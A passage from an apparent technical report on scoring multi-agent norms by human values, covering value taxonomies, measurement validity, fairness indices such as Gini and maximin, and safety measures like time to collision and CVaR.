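Recording actions in the state increases the number of possible states. A counter from 0 to 100 multiplies that number by up to 101. If the designer wants to know who lied, the state needs a yes-or-no entry for each of the 100 sellers, and together these multiply the number by up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. That is too many for methods that list every state. Methods that sample paths are much less affected, since they only have to carry 100 extra entries along each path.

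Measurement is harder outside the simulation. The platform's database records what a seller said about a rival bidder, but not whether the seller believed it. To count lies, the platform would need to see inside the sellers' programs or minds, and it regulates them with norms because it cannot do that.

### Putting the value on the action

Another option is to judge the action itself. Osman and d'Inverno define values through properties that a program can check. They argue that a property can also apply to an action, for example that lying is never acceptable, though they acknowledge that their approach may look consequentialist. Whether a program can express such a property depends on the logical language the designer chooses, and their own examples use simple propositions for readability.

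Several of the definitions of values that Osman and d'Inverno collect cover conduct as well as results, including that of the psychologist Schwartz, who writes of "desirable end states or modes of conduct". A model based on Schwartz therefore need not be consequentialist, and Sierra and colleagues add consequentialism as a separate assumption. Their preference function Prf(s, s′) compares two states, so it gives the same number to an honest sale and a dishonest one if both lead from s to s′. Extending it to Prf(s, a, s′) would allow the two sales to get different numbers, and the average per transition would still work. The final-state formula does not include the action, so a designer who uses it has to record the action in the state.

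Research on value-based practical reasoning also works with transitions, but to help an agent decide what to do. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) surveys this research, much of it by Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson. The central pattern of argument in this research is that, in the current circumstances, we should perform an action that leads to new circumstances, achieves a goal and promotes a value. The underlying model is a transition system that labels each transition with the values it promotes or demotes.

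A seller could argue for inventing a bidder because it secures the sale and promotes profit. A critic could reply that it demotes honesty. Whether the criticism succeeds depends on the audience, since one that ranks profit above honesty can reject it. This process justifies a choice for one agent and one audience, but it doesn't measure how well a rule serves honesty. If the labels for which values an action promotes or demotes depend only on the states before and after it, they miss the invented bidder, just as Prf(s, s′) does.

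Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, raise two further objections to labelling transitions. The label concerns whole states, so it is unclear which fact in the new state promoted the value. The basic labels also cannot express that a value has already reached a satisfactory level. For example, one beer may promote happiness, but eight cause a hangover. They instead have each agent rate every proposition about the world on every value, and set a minimum for each value. The agent may perform an action only if every proposition it newly makes true meets every minimum. This is a form of satisficing consequentialism, which requires results that are good enough instead of the best possible.

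### Limits that a total can override

Scoring norms by the states they lead to resembles rule consequentialism, which judges rules by the results of people generally accepting them. It then judges actions by those rules, rather than by each action's own results as act consequentialism does. If the bicycle market does better with a ban on lying, a seller who invents a bidder does wrong even when the lie harms nobody. This partly answers the objection from deceit, since buyers who keep hearing of imaginary bidders may stop trusting the market, and a long enough simulation could show sales falling. But the case for the ban then depends on that loss of trust, so a market with very gullible buyers would not need one.

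Many people think that some actions are wrong even when they lead to better results overall. Robert Nozick called limits on such actions side constraints. They restrict how one may pursue a goal and are not themselves goals to maximise. Suppose the ban works only if the platform sends 3 undercover buyers, who lie about who they are. The sellers' lies fall from 30 to 5, so the total falls to 8 with the buyers' lies included. With the counter in the state, honesty rises from 0.4 to 0.84, so sending the buyers improves the score even though a side constraint against lying would forbid it.

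The action-based total does not enforce the constraint either, because in both methods a high enough score on one value can offset a violation of another. Suppose forbidding the undercover buyers to lie scores 0.6 for honesty and -0.5 for consumer protection, and permitting it scores -0.3 and 0.25. With equal weights, the prohibition scores higher, at 0.1 against -0.05. If consumer protection counts double, the permission scores higher, at 0.2 against -0.4.

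The filter that Wyner and colleagues propose comes closer to judging norms by actions, although they designed it for an agent's own plans. If "this buyer has lied" falls below the minimum for honesty, the undercover buyer may not lie, even if lying would prevent many lies by others. Before computing any scores, a designer of norms could similarly remove every norm that requires or permits a forbidden action. In the integer program of Serramia and colleagues, this means fixing the variable for each such norm at 0.

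## Tying an abstract value to measurable features

In the bicycle market, the designer measured honesty by counting lies, but could also have counted deceived buyers or sales that fell through. Any score computed from states starts with a choice like this, and it is easy to choose badly because the program will run with any number.

### From a word to a property

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, connect abstract values to measurable features through a *value taxonomy*, a diagram with general ideas at the top and checkable conditions at the bottom. The taxonomy is a triple (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows from more general nodes (parents) to more specific ones (children), and I assigns nodes a number for their importance, though some may have none. The arrows never form a loop, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph.

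A *label node* holds a word, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". A *property node* holds a condition that a program can check in a state, for example that a member has offered help more often than she has asked for it. A node can have several parents, so the diagram need not be a tree. For instance, "equal treatment" falls under both equality and social justice.

Property nodes can appear only at the ends of branches, because, Osman and d'Inverno argue, a concrete condition can't be more general than an abstract idea. If properties could appear higher up, the designer would have to decide whether a property's depth affects its weight in the score. A branch can also end in a label. In their example, "fair reward" is one reading of fairness and has no property yet.

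Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, proposed a similar structure for engineers in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013). His hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In his example of housing for laying hens, animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen. Each lower level makes the one above it more specific and exists for its sake. Someone has to judge how much space is enough, so the lower levels can't simply be deduced from the higher ones.

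Van de Poel uses "norm" more broadly than the rest of this report does, to mean the goals and constraints for a design. His hierarchy also ends in a requirement that the product must meet, whereas a property node only describes a state. For example, "the volunteers did equal numbers of tasks" does not specify which rule would produce this result, so a program can use the same property to compare many rules.

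### Why a parent's importance is an average

Stakeholders rarely give a number for every node, so the numbers they do give have to determine the rest. Osman and d'Inverno require the importance of a parent to be some function A of the importance of its children, and they want A to have three properties:

- *Symmetry*: the order of the children makes no difference.
- *Idempotence*: if all the children have importance i, so does the parent.
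- *Monotonicity*: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Suppose the least important child has importance m and the most important has M. If every child had importance m, the parent would too, by idempotence. Raising the children from m to their actual numbers can't lower the parent, by monotonicity, so the parent has at least m. The same argument from above shows that it has at most M:

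m = A(m, …, m) ≤ A(children) ≤ A(M, …, M) = M

This rules out adding up the children, since two children at 0.4 would give a parent at 0.8. Osman and d'Inverno use the term "averaging operator" for any symmetric, monotone rule whose result always lies between the smallest and largest input. The mean, median, minimum and maximum all qualify, but they can give different results. For children at 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the mean is 0.6, the median is 0.9 and the minimum is 0. Osman and d'Inverno choose the mean for simplicity.

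If a parent's importance is the mean of its children's, a program can fill in missing numbers. If fairness has importance 0.5 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.2. But if stakeholders give fairness 0.9 and one child 0.3, the other would need 1.5, which is outside the scale of -1 to 1. Osman and d'Inverno's published procedure would assign 1.5 anyway, because it checks a parent against its children only once they all have numbers.

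The mean also depends on which branches the designer keeps. A community can declare a property irrelevant by setting its importance to 0. If fairness has two branches with importance 0 and 0.9, its own importance is 0.45, but it rises to 0.9 if the designer removes the irrelevant branch.

### Two readings of fairness in a mutual-aid group

Osman and d'Inverno's running example is uHelp, an app on which people find help with everyday tasks among people they know. Its first users were a community of single mothers, who did not want greedy members to keep asking for help without ever offering it. For them, fairness meant balanced give and take. A later group supported older people, who mostly asked for help and did not volunteer. Balanced give and take went against this group's values, so fairness came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

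The two readings can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A group has three older members and three volunteers, Ana, Ben and Carla. The volunteers do 12 tasks a month in total. In March the older members ask for no help because they can't give anything back, and the volunteers help one another. Ana does 6 tasks, Ben 5 and Carla 1, and each receives as much help as they give. In April each older member asks for help 4 times, and each volunteer does 4 tasks and asks for no help.

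The grade for "ask for no more help than you give" is 1 - 2 × (the share of members who ask for more than they give). Nobody does so in March, and three of the six members do in April. The grade for "share the volunteering evenly" depends on the number of misplaced tasks, which are those that would have to change hands for every volunteer to have 4. March has 3, since Ana has 2 too many and Ben has 1 too many. The worst case is 8, when one volunteer does everything, so the grade is 1 - 2 × (misplaced tasks)/8.

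| Feature | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for no more help than you give | 1 | 0 |
| Share the volunteering evenly | 0.25 | 1 |

March ranks higher in the first row, and April ranks higher in the second. A group that exists to support older people can hardly accept the first ranking, because older people got no help in March.

Some groups will want both properties. Osman and d'Inverno multiply the degree to which each property holds by its importance, add up the products, and divide by the number of properties. If give and take has importance 1 and holds to degree 0.5, and the even workload has importance 0.5 and holds to degree 0.9, the alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. A community in which both properties held perfectly would score only (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so scores are hard to compare between groups with different priorities. Dividing instead by the total importance,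 1.5, would make the perfect score 1.

### From state variables to a grade

The designer begins by listing the state variables. For the mutual-aid group, the app can record each member's requests, offers and completed tasks. Osman and d'Inverno show why offers and completed tasks should be separate entries. They imagine a first version of give and take that compares a member's requests with the number of times others have chosen that member to help. Under this version, the app stops members from asking for help if they offer constantly but nobody picks them. A second version counts offers instead, which is possible only if the app has recorded them.

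Next the designer proposes a feature and fixes its direction, meaning whether more of it is better or worse. The direction is easy to get wrong. Osman and d'Inverno's printed formula for give and take divides requests by offers. The property holds when the result is greater than 1, and its degree of satisfaction then rises with the ratio. Someone who asked ten times and offered once would therefore count as fairer than someone who asked once and offered ten times, which is the reverse of what the single mothers wanted.

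Then the designer decides which states count as -1, 0 and 1. In Montes and Sierra's definition, a state graded -1 strongly opposes the value, one graded 0 is neutral towards it, and one graded 1 strongly promotes it. Reversing the sign of the give-and-take formula would fix its direction, but a member who asked as often as she offered would get 0 and one who never asked would get 1. If balance is the ideal, the balanced member should get 1.

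The position of the neutral point can determine which norm scores higher. For the even workload, Osman and d'Inverno use a formula that gives 1 to a perfectly even split, 0 at a threshold the designer chooses, and -1 to the worst case, with straight lines in between. Suppose that norm A always leaves 4 of the 12 tasks misplaced, while norm B leaves either none or 8, the worst case, with equal odds. Norm B averages 0 wherever the threshold lies. Norm A scores -(4 - 2)/(8 - 2) = -0.33 if the threshold is 2 misplaced tasks, which is worse than norm B, but 1 - 4/6 = 0.33 if the threshold is 6, which is better. Both thresholds rank the states in the same order, but moving the threshold changes the distances between scores, which affect the average.

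Two recent projects on medical ethics in language models define their scales differently. *MedConstBench* (2026) splits each of four ethical principles into three criteria, and judges rate a model's answer on each criterion from 0 to 2. The criteria for justice are considering fair treatment and the distribution of resources, attending to vulnerable groups and practical constraints, and avoiding bias. A 0 means "not met, or contradicted", so an answer that ignores vulnerable groups gets the same rating as one that dismisses them. *MedConstBench* then averages the three ratings, so an openly biased answer that scored 2 on the other two criteria would get (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33 out of 2 for justice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) instead labels each clinical choice as promoting, neutral to or violating a value, which distinguishes neglect from violation.

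Finally, the designer tests the grades on cases people agree about, preferably cases they settled before seeing any scores. In the easy cases for the workload feature, an equal split should get 1, one volunteer doing everything should get -1, and swapping Ana's and Ben's loads should change nothing. Other cases reveal problems, such as a month without any tasks, which gets a 1 because no task is misplaced, although the older members got no help. The designer can argue that fairness concerns only how the work is split, but then needs another value to cover the help itself.

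If Ben and Carla leave and Ana does all 12 tasks, the grade depends on how the program identifies volunteers. If it counts only people who did a task that month, Ana is the only volunteer, the workload is perfectly even, and the grade is 1. The designer then has to change the feature, for example by counting everyone on a fixed list of volunteers.

### What makes a feature good

Decision analysts face the same problem when they choose how to measure the objectives of a policy. Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory, in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), distinguish three kinds of measure. A *natural* attribute has a common interpretation and measures the objective directly, as cost in euros does. A *constructed* attribute is a scale built for the purpose, such as a frailty index for patients. A *proxy* attribute measures something related to the objective but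 not the objective itself. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "proxy" in work on norms, which covers any feature that stands in for a value. Keeney and Gregory advise analysts to use a natural attribute if there is one, a constructed one otherwise, and a proxy only when neither is practical.

The count of misplaced tasks is a proxy in their sense if the aim is to share the burden of volunteering, because tasks differ in how much they demand. Keeney and Gregory also list five properties that a good attribute should have, and the count does better on some than on others:

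| Property | What it requires | The count of misplaced tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Each level corresponds clearly to a consequence | Weak: 3 misplaced tasks can mean loads of 6, 5 and 1 or of 7, 3 and 2 |
| Comprehensive | It covers the full range of consequences, and its built-in value judgements are reasonable | Weak: collecting a parcel counts as much as sitting up all night with someone |
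| Direct | It describes the consequence of interest | Weak: hours would be closer to the burden |
| Operational | People can obtain the data and make trade-offs with it | Good: the app records who did each task |
| Understandable | People can grasp and communicate it | Good: "three tasks should have gone to someone else" |

These properties can conflict. Osman and d'Inverno suggest measuring unevenness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is about 0.18 for the March loads. The divergence distinguishes loads of 6, 5 and 1 from loads of 7, 3 and 2, but few volunteers could say whether 0.18 is a lot. Recording hours would be more direct than counting tasks, but somebody would have to log them.

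### Reliability and validity

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach use a different set of tests in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They treat fairness as a *construct*, something people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can. Like social scientists, they examine a measure's *reliability* (whether it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed) and its *construct validity* (whether it captures the intended construct).

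The designer wants to know how fairly the group works in general, and one month's records are a small sample, even though any two programs that read them will get the same task counts. Suppose the app assigns each task at random, with equal odds for each of the three volunteers. No procedure treats them more equally, yet on average about 1.9 of the month's 12 tasks will be misplaced, for an average grade of 0.52. Over a year with 144 tasks, an average of about 7 will be misplaced, and the average grade will be 0.86.

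A measure should not vary with things unrelated to the construct, a requirement that Jacobs and Wallach call *discriminant validity*. In the calculation above, the grade rises from 0.52 to 0.86 only because there are more tasks, so a group with few tasks looks less fair than a group with many, even when both use the same procedure. The designer could correct for this by comparing groups over equal numbers of tasks.

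Human ratings also need reliability checks, and raw agreement is a poor one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 research papers and agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable. But about nine in ten papers did, and two annotators who answered "yes" at random nine times in ten would agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.269.

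A measure has *face validity* if it looks plausible, and the volunteers would probably accept a count of misplaced tasks. A measure has *content validity* if it covers everything the construct includes. This is harder to achieve when people disagree about the construct, as the single mothers and the group for older people do. Even within the group for older people, the count doesn't include how heavy the tasks are.

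To test *convergent validity*, the designer compares the feature with other measures of the same thing. For example, volunteers could answer a monthly survey on whether they do more than their share. If Ana complains every month while the count is near zero, she may be getting all the night shifts. To test *predictive validity*, the designer could check whether volunteers leave after uneven months. To test what Jacobs and Wallach call *hypothesis validity*, the designer could check whether groups with a rota score higher than groups in which whoever answers first gets the task. If they don't, the feature is suspect.

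They also include *consequential validity*, which concerns what happens once people use the measure. The members whom nobody picked are a simple example, because the app then barred them from asking for help.

### Four values in a Barcelona hospital

A designer can run most of these tests alone, but someone must still decide whose idea of fairness the feature should capture. Montes and Sierra leave this decision to the designer. Osman and d'Inverno divide the work: stakeholders discuss and agree on the labels, and engineers write the properties. The values in uHelp came from meetings with potential users, whereas institutions supplied the values for doctors and firefighters. Values can also vary by place within one profession. Osman and d'Inverno found that firefighters in Costa Rica had categorically different values from those in Catalonia. One risk of dividing the work is that stakeholders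 never check the formulas, so errors they would recognize can go unnoticed. For example, a single mother would have noticed at once if uHelp had praised members who only ask for help.

Researchers from the same institute tried working more closely with experts at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman et al., 2024) describes several months of talks with three doctors about the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (acting for the patient's benefit), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's choices) and justice (distributing burdens and benefits fairly).

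They treat beneficence and non-maleficence as values about consequences and compare the patient's condition before and after treatment:

alignment = G( Σ gᵢ(cᵢ, cᵢ′) )

Here cᵢ and cᵢ′ are the levels of one patient variable before and after, gᵢ scores the change in it, and G converts the total of these scores into the alignment. The doctors helped choose variables that apply to almost any patient, such as frailty, expected survival, functional independence, emotional state and discomfort. The simplest version of gᵢ subtracts the new level from the old one, so a decrease counts as an improvement. This works for discomfort, but a decrease in functional independence is bad for the patient, so the designer has to reverse that scale first. The exact functions were still undecided after months of discussion.

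Autonomy and justice are values about duties, so alignment with them depends on the action. For autonomy, the talks produced three rules: inform patients unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes about treatment, and do not coerce or persuade them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave it to the medical team to mark each rule as 1 (respected) or 0 (not respected), because a program would otherwise have to interpret consent forms and bedside conversations. They suggest a weighted sum of the marks. With equal weights, coercing a well-informed patient into a treatment she wanted anyway would get two thirds of the full score. This fits badly with their description of duties, under which misinforming a patient, for example, is never acceptable. Taking the lowest of the three marks would fit better.

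No rules were found for justice, the only one of the four values that concerns people other than the patient. Yet Osman and d'Inverno report that the three doctors in their medical use case ranked justice first, ahead of non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. A hospital that scored its decisions only on the values it could already compute would leave out justice, even if its doctors ranked the values the same way.

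The team also began to collect real cases. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (2024), Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe a frail 73-year-old patient who had less than six months to live. The doctors inserted a catheter into the abdomen to make the patient more comfortable, although they did not consider it useful as a treatment. They judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, and demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency.

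If each promoted value counts as 1 and each demoted value as -1, the total is 4 - 3 = 1, and the decision looks good on balance. But pain control and quality of life are arguably part of beneficence, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the patient's values overlap with the basic ones. A taxonomy that placed both under beneficence would leave two promoted values and three demoted ones, for a total of -1.

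Three doctors can't represent a whole hospital, so the team designed a questionnaire in which many doctors and nurses judge invented patient cases. A program can then search for the functions that best fit their answers.

### Can every value be measured?

Some critics doubt that any measurable feature can adequately represent a value. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues annotated, 79% did not define values, though 90% treated them as measurable and 82% used people's preferences in their place. Smart and colleagues argue that values get their meaning from particular social and cultural situations, and that researchers come to mistake their simplified models of values for the values themselves. For example, counting misplaced tasks treats volunteering as a load to spread evenly, but for Ana it may be a friendship with one older neighbour, whom she would not want to hand over to Ben to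 improve the score.

Smart and colleagues' figures may not carry over to work on norms, because they selected from papers that cite four well-known papers, three of which are about training language models. They also apply a strict test, counting a value as measurable only if people can record it as data with negligible loss of precision. Few measures in medicine or economics would pass. Their own categories are hard to measure too. They report that 66% of the papers describe values "thinly", without social context, and only 3% "thickly", but the annotators agreed on this question 52.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.073. They do not claim to have developed an objective survey.

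A taxonomy partly answers the objection, because different communities can define fairness differently and revise their definitions as they learn. The group for older people got its own definition this way. But every branch that contributes to the score has to end in something a program can verify, so a value that people recognise only when they are in a situation can't affect the score.

Hanna Wallach and colleagues are more hopeful in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate the debate about what a concept means from the debate about how to measure it, so that people without technical training can take part in the first. In the hospital, doctors could debate what justice requires without discussing the functions g and G. They may still fail to agree on a meaning, or choose one that has no good measure.

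In a middle case, people can rank states by a value but can't say how far apart they are. An average score is then meaningless because it depends on those distances, but some comparisons still hold. Suppose norm C leads to 0 or 4 misplaced tasks with equal odds, and norm D to 4 or 8. Norm C has the higher average on every scale that gives more even splits a higher score. For norms A and B above, where one always leads to 4 misplaced tasks and the other to 0 or 8, the scale determines which average is higher. A designer who can defend only the order of the states should report these two norms as incomparable.

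## The features used for fairness and for safety

Designers probably score fairness and safety more often than any other values. Fairness features mostly compare what different agents have. Safety features have to capture rare and very bad events, so how a score averages over many paths matters much more for safety than for fairness.

### The Gini index

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini index. For n agents with holdings x₁, …, xₙ and mean holding x̄, it is

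G = (sum of |xᵢ - xⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2n²x̄)

The Gini index, G, is the average wealth gap between two agents drawn at random, divided by twice the mean wealth. G is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent out of many has everything. Montes and Sierra use 1 - 2G as their grounding function for equality, so perfect equality scores 1 and extreme inequality scores nearly -1. The random starting wealth in their tax model gives a G of about a third, so the baseline score is 0.34.

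In small groups, 1 - 2G can't reach -1, the bottom of this scale. If one of n agents has everything, G is (n - 1)/n, which is 0.995 for 200 taxpayers but only 0.5 for two players. With two players, 1 - 2G therefore never falls below 0. For the prisoner's dilemma, Montes and Sierra used 1 - 2|x - y|/(x + y), which equals 1 - 4G and does reach -1.

The index depends only on proportions, so halving everyone's wealth leaves it unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports experiments in which pairs of language models play a cooperation game. In these experiments, 1 - G forms a V when plotted against the pair's joint welfare, with peaks where both agents defect and do badly and where both cooperate and do well. An equal outcome is therefore weak evidence that the agents are being considerate.

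### Equality, the worst-off and the total

The table compares three possible distributions among four agents:

| Measure | Equal (10, 10, 10, 10) | Ladder (12, 20, 30, 40) | Straggler (8, 35, 35, 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1 - 2 × Gini | 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Smallest holding | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 102 | 113 |

The Gini index ranks the equal distribution first, although every agent has more in the ladder distribution. This is because it measures fairness by how people's shares compare. Philosophers object that such a measure favours "levelling down", since a norm that destroyed whatever the richer agents have above 10 could improve the score.

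The smallest holding encodes the *maximin* principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off as well off as possible. The ladder scores higher on this feature because its poorest agent has 12 instead of 10. But the other agents' holdings don't count, so the ladder would score the same as a society in which all four agents have 12. The total encodes the utilitarian idea that only the sum of benefits matters. The straggler has the highest total, which would not change if the poorest agent's 8 went to one of the others.

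Even measures of the same idea can rank allocations differently. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) notes that engineers often use Jain's index, (sum of xᵢ)² / (n × sum of xᵢ²), to check how evenly a network shares bandwidth. The index is 1 for an even split. It gives the ladder and the straggler 0.854 each, whereas the Gini index rates the straggler as clearly more even.

Several measures lie between the total and the minimum. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) covers four, including *α-fairness*, which sums x^(1-α)/(1-α) over the agents' amounts x, or log x if α is 1. With α = 0 this is the total, and choosing a larger α gives more weight to gains by poorer agents. At α = 2, for example, a small gain counts four times as much for an agent with 10 as for an agent with 20. The straggler still ranks first at α = 1, but the ladder does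 at α = 2.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the *generalised Gini* function alongside the minimum and the product of returns. The function sorts the agents from poorest to richest and takes a weighted sum, with weights that never increase along the list. For four agents with weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, the result equals the mean holding multiplied by 1 - G. The equal distribution scores 10, the ladder 19.6 and the straggler 23.2. Destroying wealth cannot raise this score, because no weight is negative. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) uses a similar product to grade language models that hand out tasks, multiplying 1 - G by the return on investment.

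### Who has what, and why

None of these measures changes if two agents swap holdings. Some ideas of fairness need more information than a list of amounts.

An agent *envies* another if it would rather have the other's share than its own, and a designer can count the agents who envy someone. If the shares are sums of money, everyone with less than the richest agent is envious, so there are three envious agents in the ladder and one in the straggler. But if Ana drives people to appointments and Ben shops for them, and each prefers their own task, neither envies the other, even if Ana's task takes longer. The state then has to include the agents' preferences, which they may misreport.

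Equal treatment of groups requires the state to record each agent's group. Suppose two agents in the ladder are locals and two are newcomers. If the locals have 12 and 40, the group averages are 26 and 25, a gap of 1. If the locals have 30 and 40, the averages are 35 and 16, a gap of 19. The Gini index is 0.23 in both cases. The gap between groups can also be small when members of the same group differ widely, as the locals with 12 and 40 do. A designer can compare rates in the same way, such as how often a platform fines members of each group. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025), for example, builds a fairness measure to detect bias in a prediction system.

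Reciprocity compares what agents get with what they give. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), three agents clear a warehouse. Working alone, two could shift 10 pallets each and the third could shift 4. Suppose they shift that many and share 240 euros. If each gets 80 euros, the Gini index of their pay is 0, but the slowest agent earns 20 euros per pallet and the others earn 8. If each instead gets 10 euros per pallet, the Gini index of their pay is 0.17 and that of their pay per pallet is 0. The formula is the same for pay and for pay per pallet, so the choice of x determines which idea of fairness it encodes.

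A further idea concerns how much say each agent has in a decision. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) compares three rules for a group of three agents choosing between two options. Two agents benefit only from option A and the third only from option B:

| Rule | Chance of A | Expected benefit of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Highest total | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
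| Equal say | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |

Under equal say, each agent controls a third of the probability and assigns it to the option it prefers. The equal-outcome rule scores best on both the Gini index and the minimum, even though it gives the two agents who agree no more combined influence than the third has alone.

### Rewarding agents for helping the worst-off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) uses the minimum as a target for agents that learn by trial and error. Four agents gather berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to one another. In one scenario, each agent has an allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. In the other, tall agents can harvest only from trees and short agents only from the ground.

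The Rawlsian agents receive an extra reward of 0.4 for raising the well-being of the worst-off agent, and lose 0.4 if they could have raised it but didn't. Well-being is roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. To make up for the extra reward, the Rawlsian agents get 0.8 instead of 1 for eating or finding a berry. The comparison group gets no extra reward for helping the worst-off agent, but both groups get 0.5 for throwing a berry to someone.

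The norms in this experiment are conventions that at least 90% of the agents have picked up, and the designer prescribes only the rewards. Rawlsian agents made more use of cooperative norms, such as throwing a berry if one is healthy, has some berries and has a neighbour who is badly off. Over 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, the averages in the allotment scenario were:

| Measure | Comparison group | Rawlsian agents |
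|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The rise in the lowest well-being is unsurprising, since the agents earned rewards for it. The rise in total well-being is more informative, because it means they did not achieve equality by levelling down. Neither the fewest berries eaten nor the total eaten differed significantly, and the difference in episode length was statistically significant but negligible.

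Woodgate and colleagues did not compare the Rawlsian agents with agents rewarded for a high total or a low Gini index. The experiment therefore supports rewarding concern for others, but does not show that maximin is the best way to do so. The published settings also don't fit the results. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step can't die within 50 steps, yet some episodes evidently ended early because all the agents had died.

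### Accidents and near misses

The simplest safety feature is a count of accidents, or of broken constraints such as "no two robots on the same square". It measures the harm directly, but accidents are rare. If 500 simulated paths contain no accident, the probability of an accident per path could still be 0.6%, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. A designer comparing two good traffic rules may therefore see no accidents under either.

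Near misses are more common, so they can reveal differences sooner. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the most widely used measure, *time to collision*, to work by Hayward in 1972. When one car follows another, it is

TTC = distance between the cars / speed at which the distance is shrinking

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 25 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15, has a time to collision (TTC) of 5 seconds. A designer could turn TTC into a grounding function such as min(1, TTC/2 - 1), which gives -1 at the moment of impact, 0 at 2 seconds and 1 from 4 seconds upwards. The thresholds are a judgement about how much time drivers need. Other measures account for how severe the crash would be, or compute how long a driver can wait before braking.

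*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews many such measures. It finds time to collision suitable for cars following each other but much less so at intersections. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, and at their current speeds one will clear it half a second before the other arrives. They will not collide at those speeds, so the time to collision is infinite, even though slight braking by the first car could cause a crash. It is also infinite when a car drives two metres behind another at the same speed. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

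*Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) did this for two schemes that coordinate cars at a junction. Besides time to collision, it recorded the *post-encroachment time* (the time between one car leaving a spot and the next arriving) and the braking a car would need to avoid a crash if all the others suddenly slowed down. For each simulated scenario, it kept only the most dangerous value of each measure across all vehicles and moments. The scheme that moved traffic more efficiently had significantly more critical scenarios by post-encroachment time and required braking. Averaging over all vehicles would have made these moments harder to see, because most cars at a junction are in no danger most of the time.

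### Why an average is a poor safety score

Once each path is graded by its most dangerous moment, the grades still have to be combined across paths. Montes and Sierra average them. Suppose a cautious norm always leads to a safety grade of 0.9, while a risky norm leads to 1 in 99% of runs and -1, a fatal accident, in the rest. The risky norm averages 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98, so it is rated safer. It would be rated safer as long as fewer than one run in twenty ended in a fatal accident.

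Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, reject judging a self-driving car's risk by its average outcome, because a passenger would not be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. They also reject judging it by the worst possible outcome, because a car that must never crash could never drive.

A designer could try to make the average favor the cautious norm by changing the grades. The cautious norm's usual outcome would need a grade above 0.98 here, or above 0.998 if the risky norm caused an accident in one run out of a thousand. The designer would then be adjusting the grades to a failure rate that the simulation was supposed to measure. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this kind of adjustment easily turns into "cost function hacking" and can lead a robot to behave irrationally.

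### Capping failures or averaging the worst cases

A *chance constraint* caps the probability of failure. The designer might reject any norm under which more than 0.1% of runs end in an accident, then choose the best of the remaining norms by some other score. The risky norm fails this test. A cap is easy to explain and works well for events that either happen or don't, but it ignores how bad the failures are. If failure means any collision, a norm that leads to a scratched bumper in 0.1% of runs passes, and so does one that leads to a death in 0.1% of runs.

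A cap on the chance of an accident can also mislead a designer who checks agents one at a time. Suppose two robots each have a 4% chance of an accident, independently of each other. Each meets a cap of 5%, but the chance that at least one has an accident is 1 - 0.96² = 7.8%. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole system.

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of cases. For the risky norm with α = 5%, the worst 5% of runs consist of 1% that end in a death and 4% that go well, so

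CVaR = (0.01 × (-1) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.6

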